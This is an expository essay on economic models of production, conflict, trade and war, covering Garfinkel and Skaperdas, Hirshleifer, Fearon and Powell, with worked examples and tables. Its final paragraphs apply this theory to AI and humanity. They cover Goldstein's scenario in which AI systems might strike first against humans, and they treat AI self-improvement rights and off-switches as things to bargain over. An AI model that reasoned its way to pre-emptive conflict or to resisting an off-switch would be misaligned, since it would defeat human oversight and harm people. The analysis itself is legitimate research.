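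The calculation that follows is a worked extension of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model. Let an enhancement multiply agent 1's productivity by *b* and its fighting effectiveness by *f*, so that each unit it spends on arming counts as *f* units. Agent 2 does not change. Agent 1's share is now

*p*₁ = (*fG*₁)ᵐ / ((*fG*₁)ᵐ + *G*₂ᵐ).

Each agent still arms until the goods it gives up equal *m* times the goods that go to its opponent, so β₁*G*₁ = *mp*₂*B* and β₂*G*₂ = *mp*₁*B* as before. Dividing one equation by the other and substituting the new shares gives

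*p*₁/*p*₂ = (*f*/*b*)ˢ.

The result depends on the ratio of the two factors. If *f* and *b* are equal, the agents split the output equally, whatever the value of *m*. For example, if both factors are 2, *m* = 1 and each agent has 100 units of resource, total output is (200 + 100)/2 = 150 goods, half of what the agents could produce without arming. Each agent gets 75 goods and gives up 75 to arm. Arming takes 37.5 units of agent 1's resource, because each unit could have made two goods, and 75 units of agent 2's. Agent 1's arms are twice as effective per unit, so its 37.5 units match agent 2's 75.

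Comparative advantage explains why. After the enhancement, one unit of agent 1's resource makes either two goods or as much fighting strength as two of agent 2's units. Agent 1 still gives up one good for each unit of strength, as agent 2 does. An agent that becomes twice as good at everything is in the same position as one that owns twice as much, so the paradox of power applies to it too. The enhanced agent gets less than half if its productivity grows faster than its fighting ability, and more than half if its fighting ability grows faster.

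As with unequal wealth, the formula holds only until the weaker side runs out of resources. When both factors are 3, agent 2 spends all 100 of its units on arming. Beyond that it cannot respond to further increases in agent 1's strength, and agent 1's share becomes

*p*₁ = 1 − 1/√(1 + *f*).

| Change in agent 1 | Arming by agent 1 | Arming by agent 2 | Total output | Agent 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
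| **None** | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| **4 times as productive** | 41.7 | 83.3 | 250 | 33% |
| **4 times as effective at fighting** | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 67% |
| **2 times as good at both** | 37.5 | 75 | 150 | 50% |
| **8 times as good at both** | 25 | 100 | 600 | 67% |
| **99 times as good at both** | 9.1 | 100 | 9,000 | 90% |

If only agent 1's productivity improves, agent 2 also ends up putting all its resources into fighting, once agent 1 is about 5.8 times as productive. Beyond that point, further gains in productivity leave agent 1's share at 29 per cent, because they do not help it fight. Greater fighting ability would still raise its share.

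Agent 1 spends less of its resource on arming as it improves at both tasks. In the last two rows of the table, agent 2 has stopped producing, so agent 1 has nothing to take and uses its arms only for defence. It still loses a third of its output in one case and a tenth in the other. When agent 1 is 99 times as good at both tasks, agent 2 gets 900 goods by raiding, nine times what it could make by working peacefully on its own. But if decisiveness, *m*, is 3 instead of 1, agent 2's share falls from 10 per cent to about 1.4 per cent.

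### Why neither choice is dominant

The argument from self-sufficiency concludes that seizure is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. In this model, how much an agent should arm depends on how much its opponent does. For two equally able agents with 100 units each and *m* = 1, an agent's best response is

*G*₁ = √(200*G*₂) − *G*₂.

The best response to an opponent that arms with 2 units is to arm with 18. It rises to 50 against an opponent that arms with 50, then falls to 41 against one that arms with 100, because that opponent produces nothing and leaves less to fight over. No level of arming is best against every opponent, so neither arming heavily nor producing without arms is a dominant strategy. Even an agent that puts everything into arms in equilibrium, as agent 2 does when agent 1 is eight times as good at both tasks, would do better to arm lightly if its opponent had no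 arms.

The agents nevertheless end up in a situation much like the prisoner's dilemma, in which both arm although both would be better off if neither did. Mutual disarmament fails because the contest function depends on the ratio between the two sides' arms, so even one gun gives an infinite advantage over an unarmed opponent.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, examined an alternative in which shares depend on the difference instead:

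*p*₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*G*₂ − *G*₁))).

Here *k* measures how much a given lead in arms matters. An unarmed agent now keeps something, and a small lead brings only a small advantage. If the prize is worth 100 and *k* is 0.04, the first unit of arms raises an agent's share by about one percentage point. The agent gains about 1 and gives up 1, so it has no reason to arm against an unarmed opponent. Peace is then an equilibrium between two purely selfish agents, even if they interact only once.

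One side may also submit. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one agent and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66 on arming and gets 93 per cent of the prize. The second spends nothing and keeps 7 per cent, which leaves it better off than if it had armed too.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio version to apply on an open battlefield where both sides are well informed and their weapons stay equally effective throughout. The difference version suits conflicts in which the losers can find refuge and the winners tire or get distracted. It may also take a winner a lot of effort to find and carry off everything of value, even if nobody resists. Whether selfish agents arm at all can therefore depend on the conditions of the conflict as well as on their ability.

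### Production and conflict in the laboratory

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people. The players divided their resources between production and conflict, and their relative spending on conflict determined how they shared the total they produced. Some players changed partners each round, while others kept the same one. The researchers asked whether people would cooperate or behave as the selfish equilibrium predicts, and whether poorer players would gain on richer ones.

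Players mostly behaved as the equilibrium predicts, but were somewhat more cooperative. They cooperated more when they had a fixed partner and in later rounds. When one player departed from the equilibrium, the other tended to depart in the same direction, which suggested to Durham and colleagues that players were learning to cooperate. In *On the Escalation and De-Escalation of Conflict*, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013) write that the experiments broadly support the model's qualitative predictions, including the paradox of power.

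Lacomba and colleagues ran their own version with 76 people at the University of Amsterdam. Each player received 1,000 points a round and decided how many to spend on conflict. A lottery then picked the winner, with chances proportional to spending, and the winner could take as much of the loser's remaining points as they wanted. If neither player spent anything, both kept all their points.

With *m* = 1, the theory predicts that players will spend half their points on conflict, and players who care only about their own earnings should never spend more than half, whatever they expect from their opponents. Players who faced a new opponent every round spent 63 per cent on average, starting at 52 per cent and reaching 71.5 per cent by the tenth round. Those who had had a lower chance of winning than their opponent increased their spending sharply, while those with the higher chance didn't reduce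 theirs. Winners took 98 per cent of what the losers had left.

Part of the excess seems to come from the lottery. In a separate treatment, spending determined each player's share directly, as in the experiments by Durham and colleagues. People in that treatment spent 58 per cent, which is closer to the prediction but still above it. So the model correctly predicts that people will divide their effort between producing and fighting, but it can underestimate how much they fight.

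Players who kept the same partner for ten rounds spent only 38 per cent on conflict on average, but pairs differed widely. Thirteen of the 38 pairs had at least five rounds in which neither side spent anything on conflict. The other 25 pairs never had a peaceful round and spent 55 per cent, not much less than strangers did.

Some of the peaceful pairs avoided conflict from the start. The others reached peace only after one player left themselves defenceless by spending nothing. If the winner then took relatively little, peace followed in the next round 44 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent if the winner took a lot. Durham and colleagues had found little lasting peace even between fixed partners. Lacomba and colleagues suggest this was because the earlier game had no completely peaceful outcome and gave winners no chance to show restraint.

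### Bargaining, and what there is to seize

The model covers a single period, so its agents gain nothing later from keeping the peace now. The fixed pairs in Amsterdam show how much difference the prospect of future dealings can make. The model also leaves out bargaining, although two armed agents often have good reason to settle. Suppose fighting would destroy a fifth of the output. In the example with two equal agents, each would then expect 40 goods from a fight, but would get 50 if they instead divided the goods in proportion to their arms.

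A settlement of this kind saves the goods that a fight would destroy, but each agent still puts 50 units into arms, because its arms determine how much it can demand. As Garfinkel and Skaperdas emphasise, the rule for dividing the goods affects how heavily the agents arm. If each agent receives what it would expect from a fight plus half of what they save by not fighting, an extra unit of arms brings in less. Each then puts about 44 units into arms and gets about 56 goods. The agents can keep to such a bargain without an outside authority, since each still has the arms to fight if the other breaks it.

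The model also assumes that the agents can fight over every good either of them makes. An agent that can keep some of its output out of reach has less to lose and a stronger reason to produce. But neither agent can seize the resources the other uses to make those goods, so agent 1 can take agent 2's bread but not its oven. The argument that self-sufficiency leads to seizure is mostly about seizing resources like the oven.

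A further worked extension shows how much this matters. Let the agents fight over 200 units of energy that neither of them holds securely, and let them pay for their arms with other energy that nobody can take. As before, *m* is 1 and agent 1 becomes better at everything by the same factor, *f*. Its higher productivity makes the disputed energy worth *f* times as many goods to it, but it also makes the energy it spends on arms worth *f* times as many. These two effects cancel out, and only the improvement in fighting remains. Both agents spend the same amount of energy on arming, and agent 1's share is

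*p*₁ = *f* / (*f* + 1).

If agent 1 is twice as good at everything, it gets two-thirds of the energy in a fight over energy, but only half the goods in a fight over goods. If it is eight times as good, it gets eight-ninths of the energy or two-thirds of the goods. A uniform enhancement therefore favours the stronger agent from the start when the fight is over resources. Each side also spends less on arms as the gap widens, because extra arms do less to change the result of a one-sided contest. Each side spends 50 units of energy when the agents are equal, about 44 when agent 1 is twice as good, and about 20 when it is eight times as good.

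## When self-sufficiency leads to withdrawal instead of seizure

An agent in these models of production and conflict cannot withdraw, because its opponent can always fight over what it makes. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add a second way to make a living that is less productive but safe from theft. They use it to study when agents will trade goods they have to guard.

### Armed exchange or a safe living at home

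Two identical agents each have *R* units of a resource. Each unit can make either one unit of arms or one unit of a good that the agents produce jointly. Joint production represents trade. Neither agent gets any of the good unless both contribute, and their arms determine how they share it. An agent can instead stay at home and turn each unit of its resource into γ < 1 units of an inferior good that nobody can steal.

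Agents that trade behave as in the basic model, so each spends *mR*/(*m* + 1) on arms and ends up with *R*/(*m* + 1) of the joint good. An agent that stays at home needs no arms and gets γ*R*, so home production pays better if

γ > 1/(*m* + 1).

Suppose that *m* is 1 and each agent has 100 units. Armed exchange then gives each agent 50. If γ is 0.4, withdrawing gives each only 40, so they do better to trade, even though they put half their resources into arms. If γ rises to 0.6, withdrawing gives each 60, so both withdraw and neither arms. Secure trade, without arms, would give each 100.

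Greater self-sufficiency therefore ends both trade and fighting, and leaves both agents better off. An agent here can take only what others bring to the exchange, so it gains nothing from arms once they stay at home. This is why self-sufficiency doesn't lead to seizure in this case, contrary to the argument that it would.

The threshold depends on decisiveness as well as on ability. If *m* is 3, armed exchange yields only 25, so agents withdraw even when they are 30 per cent as productive at home. An enhancement that doubled output in both activities would leave the choice unchanged, because γ measures home production relative to joint production. An enhancement pushes agents towards withdrawal only if it helps them more when they work alone than when they work together.

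In this comparison, the choice is all or nothing. If agents can divide their effort, one could contribute a token amount to joint production, make mostly home goods and arm just enough to take some of what the other produces. With *m* = 1, this starts to benefit that agent when γ is about 0.44, so armed exchange can break down a little sooner than the formula implies.

Exchange can also fail to start. Self-sufficiency is always an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by preparing to trade with a partner that stays self-sufficient. If γ is 0.3, an agent gets 30 for certain by staying self-sufficient, while preparing for exchange brings 50 if the other agent also prepares and nothing if it does not. Preparing is therefore worth the risk only if the agent thinks its partner is more than 60 per cent likely to prepare too.

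An agent's withdrawal can harm its partner without any violence. If an enhancement raises γ to 0.6 for one agent but leaves it at 0.3 for the other, the first withdraws and gains 10, while the second loses its partner and falls from 50 to 30.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas think the model helps explain why traders and warriors were so often the same people. The Vikings, the Venetians and the Dutch and English East India companies all traded and waged war. *Trade, Insecurity, and the Costs of Conflict*, by Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2022), quotes a seventeenth-century governor-general of the Dutch company: "We cannot make war without trade nor trade without war." Garfinkel and Skaperdas also cite more elaborate models of exchange without secure property. In one of these, published by James Anderson and Douglas Marcouiller in 2005, agents choose whether to prey on others, and this predation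 is a barrier to trade.

### If others can reach the home good

The peaceful result depends on home output being safe. In a worked extension that drops this assumption, both agents live entirely on home production, with γ = 0.6 and *m* = 1, and fight over a share θ of everything they make. Each agent spends θ*R*/2 on arms and ends up with γ*R*(1 − θ/2) goods.

| Share of home output that others can take | Units each agent spends on arms | Goods each agent ends up with |
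|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 60 |
| **One third** | 16.7 | 50 |
| **Two thirds** | 33.3 | 40 |
| **All** | 50 | 30 |

Self-sufficiency brings peace only to the extent that it also protects goods from seizure. Once others can take more than a third of home output, both agents would be better off with armed exchange, which yields 50. If others can take all of it, self-sufficient agents arm as heavily as traders and end up with less.

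An agent may be able to hide or guard its finished goods more easily than the land, energy or compute it needs to make them. Nile water is another such input for Egypt. According to *Globalization and Insecurity* (Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2008), Egypt has threatened to bomb water facilities upstream if its neighbours, especially Ethiopia, went ahead with irrigation projects. Egypt would still need the water even if it stopped trading with Ethiopia.

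A second model in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's chapter deals with this case. Two countries each have *R* units of labour, which nobody can seize, and they both claim the same land. They use labour either for arms or, together with land, to make butter:

*B* = *T*ᵅ*L*¹⁻ᵅ,

where *T* is land, *L* is labour and α measures how important land is. The countries divide the land in proportion to their arms. Without any trade, each spends

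α*R*/(2 − α)

on arms. If *R* is 100, this comes to 11 units when α is 0.2, 33 when it is 0.5 and 67 when it is 0.8. Two countries that exchange nothing may therefore arm heavily, and the more their output depends on the contested input instead of labour, the more heavily they arm.

### When trade itself raises arming

When both countries buy and sell on a world market, each spends a quarter of the market value of the contested land on arms, so its arming depends on the world price. The table uses 200 units of land, 100 units of labour in each country and α = 0.5, with prices in units of labour.

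| World price of a unit of land | Labour each country spends on arms | Butter each country ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| **No trade** | 33.3 | 81.6 |
| **0.4** | 20 | 94.9 |
| **0.67** | 33.3 | 81.6 |
| **1** | 50 | 75 |
| **3** | 100 | 86.6 |

A world price of 0.67 equals the value of land in the countries without trade, so opening up to trade changes nothing. If land is cheaper abroad, a country can buy it instead of fighting for it, and trade brings more butter and less arming. If land is more expensive abroad, each captured unit is worth more, so the countries arm more. At a price of 1, the extra arming outweighs the gains from trade. At a price of 3, both countries put all their labour into arms and live by selling land, but they still have more butter than without trade because the land is so valuable.

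Trade therefore tends to ease a dispute when the rivals import the contested resource, or goods made with it, and to worsen it when they export either. Garfinkel and colleagues add that two countries may be unable to withdraw from trade that harms them both. In a version of their model where each country first decides whether to open its borders, both choose free trade even at prices that leave them worse off than if both had stayed closed.

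Trade can raise arming even when the partners have nothing to gain from it. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Insecure Property and the Efficiency of Exchange*, compare two ways of settling a dispute over land. The agents can divide the land and produce separately, or they can pool all their land and labour and bargain over the output. If the agents are identical, pooling produces nothing extra, but each agent arms more heavily because they are bargaining over the whole output instead of only the land. With the land and labour from the last example and the paper's bargaining rule, each agent puts about 35 units into arms if they will only divide the land, and ends up with 80 units of butter. If they expect to pool, each puts about 45 units into arms and ends up with 74 units of butter.

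Exchange is more worthwhile when the agents differ more in what they own, because they gain more from trade. It is also more worthwhile when the contested resource accounts for most of the value of output, because pooling then adds little to what is already at stake. Agents that enhancement has made more alike may do better with a settlement that divides the resource without further trade. Skaperdas and Syropoulos see a historical parallel in feudal Europe, where insecurity was widespread and manors were nearly self-sufficient.

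Whether rivals trade with each other or with other countries also affects their incentive to arm. Suppose two rivals sell different goods to each other. A country that seizes more land produces more of its own export and leaves its rival with less to sell, so its exports become cheaper and its imports more expensive. Garfinkel and colleagues conclude that trade between rivals can reduce arming for this reason. If the rivals instead sell the same good to other countries, each has an extra reason to arm, because seizing land from its rival raises the price of its own exports.

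### Whether lost trade removes a restraint on war

Self-sufficiency may remove a reason not to attack, even if it gives an agent no new reason to attack. Montesquieu argued in 1748 that trade leads to peace because it makes nations depend on each other. On this view, war disrupts a country's trade as well as killing its people and ruining its cities, so a country that needs nothing from its enemy has less to lose by fighting.

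Lost trade can be a substantial part of the cost of war. Thoenig cites a study by Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor that puts the cost of the Second World War to the average belligerent at 6.6 per cent of its GDP, and the value of the lost trade at 2.5 per cent. Yet the First World War broke out after decades of growing trade, so the threat of losing trade does not reliably prevent war.

*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) offers an explanation based on a model in which countries try to settle disputes by negotiation, but each knows more than its opponent about how well it would fare in a war. Each may exaggerate its prospects to get better terms, and talks are most likely to fail when the two sides would lose little by fighting. Trade between them increases that loss, but trade with the rest of the world reduces it, because a country with many other suppliers can more easily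 do without its enemy.

They tested this on pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, counting displays and uses of force as well as full wars. Pairs that traded more with each other had a lower risk of conflict, and pairs that traded more with other countries had a higher risk. Both effects were concentrated among neighbours, which have the most to quarrel about. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, they estimated the risk of conflict in 2000 and what it would have been if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

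| Trade as a share of GDP | Risk of conflict in 2000 |
|---|---|
| **Actual levels in 2000** | 4.46% |
| **Trade with each other back at its 1970 level** | 4.81% |
| **Trade with everyone else back at its 1970 level** | 3.41% |
| **Both back at their 1970 levels** | 3.67% |

By this estimate, three decades of globalisation raised the risk between neighbours from 3.67 to 4.46 per cent, or by about a fifth. An agent that replaces one partner's goods with its own loses a restraint on fighting that partner, but one that cuts back on trade with everyone may become more peaceful, at least while it still needs its neighbours.

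This evidence faces the problem of reverse causation. Low trade and conflict might be linked only because countries trade less when they are fighting or expect to fight. Martin and colleagues found that trade between two countries falls by 22 to 38 per cent in the year of a conflict, depending on the method, and takes more than a decade to recover. A third factor may also affect both trade and conflict. A shared border, for instance, encourages trade and gives countries something to fight over.

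To deal with this, they used trade figures from four years before each observation and compared each pair of countries with itself at other times. They also looked for changes in trade that had nothing to do with the pair's own relations, such as those caused by European tariff cuts for poor countries. The harmful effect of trade with others held in all these tests. The peaceful effect of trade between the two countries disappeared when they compared each pair with itself, but returned when they used the outside changes in trade. They attribute the disappearance to poor trade data for countries in conflict, which is plausible but leaves this half of the result less certain. Vincent Vicard also found, in a later study, that trade with others made disputes more likely to escalate, but he found no significant effect of trade between the two sides.

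The newest evidence is stronger. In *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied data from 1962 to 2014, using the fact that improvements in air transport relative to shipping increased trade more between some countries than others. They found that trade reduces both the probability and intensity of conflict. According to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, doubling the trade between two countries lowers their risk of militarised conflict by about 30 per cent. If the same relationship holds in reverse, halving their trade would raise the risk by about 43 per cent.

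Better air transport is a good source of evidence because a dispute between two countries does not cause it. But aircraft also carry tourists, migrants and diplomats, who might improve relations even without trade in goods. The estimate also can't be extended to zero trade, because it implies that each further halving of trade would raise the risk again, without limit.

Dependence can also cause war. In *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, Bonfatti and O'Rourke ask why Japan, a rising power, attacked the West in 1941, when most theories of pre-emptive war predict that the leading powers would attack first. In their model, a country that relies on imports of strategic goods may strike first if its rivals could blockade it. A more self-sufficient Japan would have had less reason to attack.

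No country in these data was completely self-sufficient, but a model by Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, makes it possible to work out what the theory implies for one. For two evenly matched countries, let *D* be the cost of a war to both of them, added together, as a share of consumption. In his calibration,

*D* = 2*d* + 0.461*B* − (*d* − 0.026)*M*.

Here *d* is the share of each country's productivity that war destroys, which Thoenig sets at 0.08. *B* is the sum of the shares of their spending that the two countries spend on imports from each other, and *M* is the same sum for imports from everyone else. The chance of settling a dispute peacefully is (*D*/0.163)², or 1 if *D* exceeds 0.163. The first three rows of the table are Thoenig's estimates for 2018, and the others apply his formula to countries that import nothing.

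| Pair of countries | Imports from each other (*B*) | Imports from elsewhere (*M*) | Chance of settling a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **France and Germany** | 27.3% | 105.4% | 100% |
| **Russia and Ukraine** | 7.3% | 65.5% | 94% |
| **Average pair of near neighbours** | 3.6% | 105% | 53% |
| **Two self-sufficient countries** | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| **The same, if war does half as much damage** | 0 | 0 | 24% |
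| **The same, if war does no damage** | 0 | 0 | 0% |

These figures leave out deaths and any political or moral preference for peace, so they measure only the economic restraint on war. By that measure, two self-sufficient countries have more reason to avoid war with each other than typical neighbours, which buy little from each other and much more from other countries. Typical neighbours can replace some of the output that war destroys with imports from elsewhere, while self-sufficient countries have no such imports.

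Self-sufficient countries hold back from war here because it would damage their own production. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, by contrast, self-sufficiency brings peace because home production is safe. The two results are compatible if safety means neither side has anything the other could take. The danger comes from an agent that would lose little in a war and gain little from trade, and whose neighbour has land or energy it could take.

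## How patience and shifting power change the choice

An agent that profits from its first raid may later lose more than it gained if the victim refuses to deal with it or hits back. A more patient agent (one with a higher δ) gives these later losses more weight. Patience therefore usually makes an agent less likely to attack, but under some conditions it makes the agent more willing to fight.

### What a cheated partner can withhold

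Suppose two agents meet in every period. Each gets 3 by trading honestly, but either can take the other's goods without paying and get 5. A cheated partner stops trading for good, and the cheat then has to live alone on 1. Since an agent gives each period δ times the weight of the one before, honest trade is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ),

and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. In general, an agent trades honestly if

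δ ≥ (take − trade) / (take − alone).

If living alone yields 2.5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 0.8. If it yields 3, no amount of patience is enough. Self-sufficiency weakens cooperation here because the agent loses much less when the partner leaves, even though cheating brings in no more than before. An enhancement that doubled every payoff would leave the threshold at 0.5.

If only one agent becomes more self-sufficient, its partner can keep it honest by offering better terms. With δ = 0.7, an agent that would get 2.5 without trade cheats if honest trade gives it 3, but gains nothing by cheating if honest trade gives it 3.25. The partner then gets 2.75 and stays honest too, because it would get only 1 without trade.

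The prospect of self-sufficiency can undermine trade before an agent becomes self-sufficient. Suppose that in each period an agent has a 50% chance of no longer needing its partner. It then gives future trade only half the usual weight, so with δ = 0.9 its effective patience is 0.45 and it cheats at once. If both sides know when the agent will become self-sufficient, trade may never start. The agent would cheat in the last period before that date, so its partner would refuse to trade then. The previous period would then become the last one in which they could trade, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period.

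Skill at hiding theft also raises the level of patience needed for cooperation. An agent that can cheat for three periods before its partner notices collects the payoff of 5 three times, which raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.79.

### Deterrence without trade

A victim can fight back as well as stop trading. Suppose an agent gets 3 each period on its own and has no use for trade. It could seize its neighbour's goods and get 5 once, but this would start a lasting war in which it gets 0. Peace is worth 3/(1 − δ) and seizure is worth 5, so the agent refrains from seizure if δ is at least 0.4. This agent needs less patience to keep the peace than the trader needs to stay honest, even though it gains nothing from trade.

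The earlier formula also applies here if the payoff from peace replaces the payoff from trade, and the payoff after seizure replaces the payoff from living alone. Seizure yields 5 in every row of the table.

| Situation | Payoff from peace | Payoff after seizure | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trader whose partner would stop trading** | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **The same trader, more self-sufficient** | 3 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
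| **Self-sufficient agent facing a lasting war** | 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **The same agent, more productive at home** | 4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Self-sufficient agent that war would barely harm** | 3 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| **Self-sufficient agent that war could not harm** | 3 | 3 | No amount is enough |

A more self-sufficient agent has less reason to fear a boycott, but it has more to lose at home in a destructive war, so the threat of war can still deter it even if trade ends. Deterrence fails against an agent whose victims cannot hurt it, though even that agent may prefer to tax its neighbours every year rather than rob them once.

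A lasting war also hurts the victim, which might prefer to accept its loss and live in peace. But a short punishment is enough to deter a patient raider. With δ = 0.9, one period of war lowers the raider's payoff in the next period by 3. The raider values that loss at 2.7 today, more than the 2 it gains from the raid. If the raider keeps land that adds 2 to its income in every later period, the land is worth far more than the raider loses in one period of war, so the victim must win the land back or go on fighting to deter the raid.

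### When patience favours war

All of these thresholds apply only if the victim survives to refuse trade or fight back. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again, however many times, does not protect either of them, because a dead victim cannot retaliate.

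Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if victory removes a rival for good, patience can even cause war. In their model, two equal agents dispute a resource in each of two periods. If they settle in the first period, they have to arm and bargain again in the second. If they fight, the winner takes everything in both periods and has no one left to arm against, but the war destroys part of the resource in both. They fight if

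φ > (1 + δ) / (1 + δ + δ*m*/2),

where φ is the share of the resource that survives a war and *m* is decisiveness.

Suppose the resource is worth 200 in each period, *m* is 1 and war destroys 15 per cent. An agent that fights has an even chance of getting 170 in each period, so it expects 85 + 85δ. An agent that settles gets 100 now. In the second period it gets another 100 but spends 42.5 of it on arms, so settling is worth 100 + 57.5δ. Both figures leave out the first period's arms, which the agents have already bought. An agent therefore does better by fighting if δ is above about 0.55, and by settling if it is lower.

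War is attractive here only because the winner saves money on arms. If the agents could agree not to arm in the second period, settling would bring each 100 + 100δ and war would never be the better choice. Garfinkel and Skaperdas acknowledge that agents who meet indefinitely may develop norms that keep arming low, and that patience helps to sustain these norms. They also cite two studies in which a longer future led to more arming. So patience helps peace where agents can limit their arming and a defeated agent can recover, but undermines it where only heavy arming keeps the peace and a single victory would end the contest.

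Greater decisiveness makes this kind of war more likely, because an armed peace then uses up more resources. When *m* is 0.5, agents that weigh both periods equally will fight if war destroys less than 11 per cent of the resource. When *m* is 1, that threshold rises to 20 per cent.

### Why a side that is about to fall behind may attack

War between rational agents is puzzling because it destroys things they could have shared. Fearon imagines two players who can divide $100 or fight for it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so each expects $30 from a fight. Any division that gives both more than $30 is better for both. If A's chance of winning is *p* and war costs the two sides *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ, as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

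*p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ.

This is the bargaining range. An enhancement that raises A's chance of winning to 70 per cent moves the range from $30–$70 to $50–$90, but does not close it. A may demand more, and the weaker side may have to give way, but neither gains by fighting. Lower fighting costs narrow the range. If the odds were even and fighting cost each player only $1, they would have to agree on a division that gave A between $49 and $51.

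Fearon assumes that the players can divide the prize and do not enjoy gambling. He thinks indivisible prizes seldom explain wars, since states can compensate each other or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. He concludes that rational states fight mainly because they have private information that they cannot credibly share, or because they cannot commit to a bargain that both would prefer to war.

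*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how a shift in power creates a commitment problem. Suppose A and B share an output of 100 in every period, and each has an even chance of winning a war today. From the next period on, A would have a 90 per cent chance of winning. War permanently destroys 20 per cent of output, and the winner takes the rest. Both sides have a discount factor (δ) of 0.9.

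If B attacks now, it has an even chance of getting 80 in every period, which is worth

40 / (1 − 0.9) = 400.

If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole 100 this period. From the next period A can expect 72 from a war (90 per cent of 80), so it will accept no less in a bargain, and B gets at most 28. Waiting is therefore worth at most

100 + 0.9 × 28 / (1 − 0.9) = 352.

So B attacks. Each side expects 400 from this war, but would get 500 from a lasting even split. A would gladly promise that split today, but once it is stronger it can demand 72, and B will do better by accepting than by fighting. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept, and need not fear a later attack. Patience again favours war. If B were less patient, with a δ of 0.8, it would wait, because waiting would be worth 212 and attacking only 200.

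Powell finds the same mechanism behind two other kinds of war. The first arises when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, either would win 70 per cent of the time by attacking first, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each then needs at least 60 to hold back, but there is only 100 to divide. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer. The second kind arises when a concession strengthens the side that receives it. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more.

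Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example above, fighting solves it by assumption, since the winner takes everything for good. If A could recover after losing and resume its rise, B would soon face the same choice again and would have less reason to start the war.

### Enhancement that is uneven or keeps compounding

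An enhancement that reaches one side first can shift power in this way. According to Powell, bargaining breaks down if the shift within one period is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. The speed of the change therefore matters more than its final size. The table extends the example to several paths of growth. Its figures for A's fighting ability are based on both sides spending equally on arms. Attacking now is worth 400 to B in every row.

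| How A's power grows | A's chance of winning next period | Most that B can get by waiting | B's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One jump to a 90% chance of winning** | 90% | 352 | Attack |
| **Four equal steps to a 90% chance** | 60% | 528 | Wait |
| **Fighting ability doubles every period, *m* = 1** | 67% | 482 | Wait |
| **Fighting ability doubles every period, *m* = 3** | 89% | 360 | Attack |
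| **Fighting ability rises tenfold every period, *m* = 1** | 91% | 345 | Attack |

When A grows stronger gradually, it can keep the peace by giving B all the output in the early periods, before A is strong enough to want the arrangement changed. If ability doubles every period, peace can still hold when a lead in arms is not very decisive, but war follows when *m* is 3, because a single doubling then nearly decides the contest.

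Compounding growth also raises output, which can either discourage or encourage an attack by B. In the example of the single jump to 90 per cent, output could also rise from 100 to 150 at the same time. If war would prevent this growth, attacking is still worth 400 to B, while waiting is worth up to 478, so B waits. If the winner of a war would still get the growth, attacking is worth 580 and B has more reason to attack than before.

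Fear of decline seems to have contributed to wars but seldom caused them on its own. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon therefore thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause it. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, add that large and rapid shifts in economic power are extremely rare.

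Advanced AI could make rapid shifts in power less rare. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI systems' capacity for cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast as humans'. It concludes that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years. These figures don't show how much the odds in a war would change in a given month, which also depends on how quickly anyone could turn the new knowledge into weapons.

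Simon Goldstein, who modelled humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma with Peter Salib, applies the theory to a conflict between them in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humanity. He expects their power to grow because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may come to improve themselves. Humans might then strike while they still can, or the AIs might foresee this and strike first.

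Goldstein also sees no obvious compromise over whether AIs may improve themselves, because even a limited right to do so would shift power a little. This is too pessimistic, since small shifts in power need not prevent a bargain. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's showing that two states can bargain peacefully over territory that makes its owner stronger, provided that small transfers change the odds of winning a war only slightly. A limited right to self-improvement could meet this condition if the improvements came in small steps. An off-switch is harder to divide because it either works or does not.

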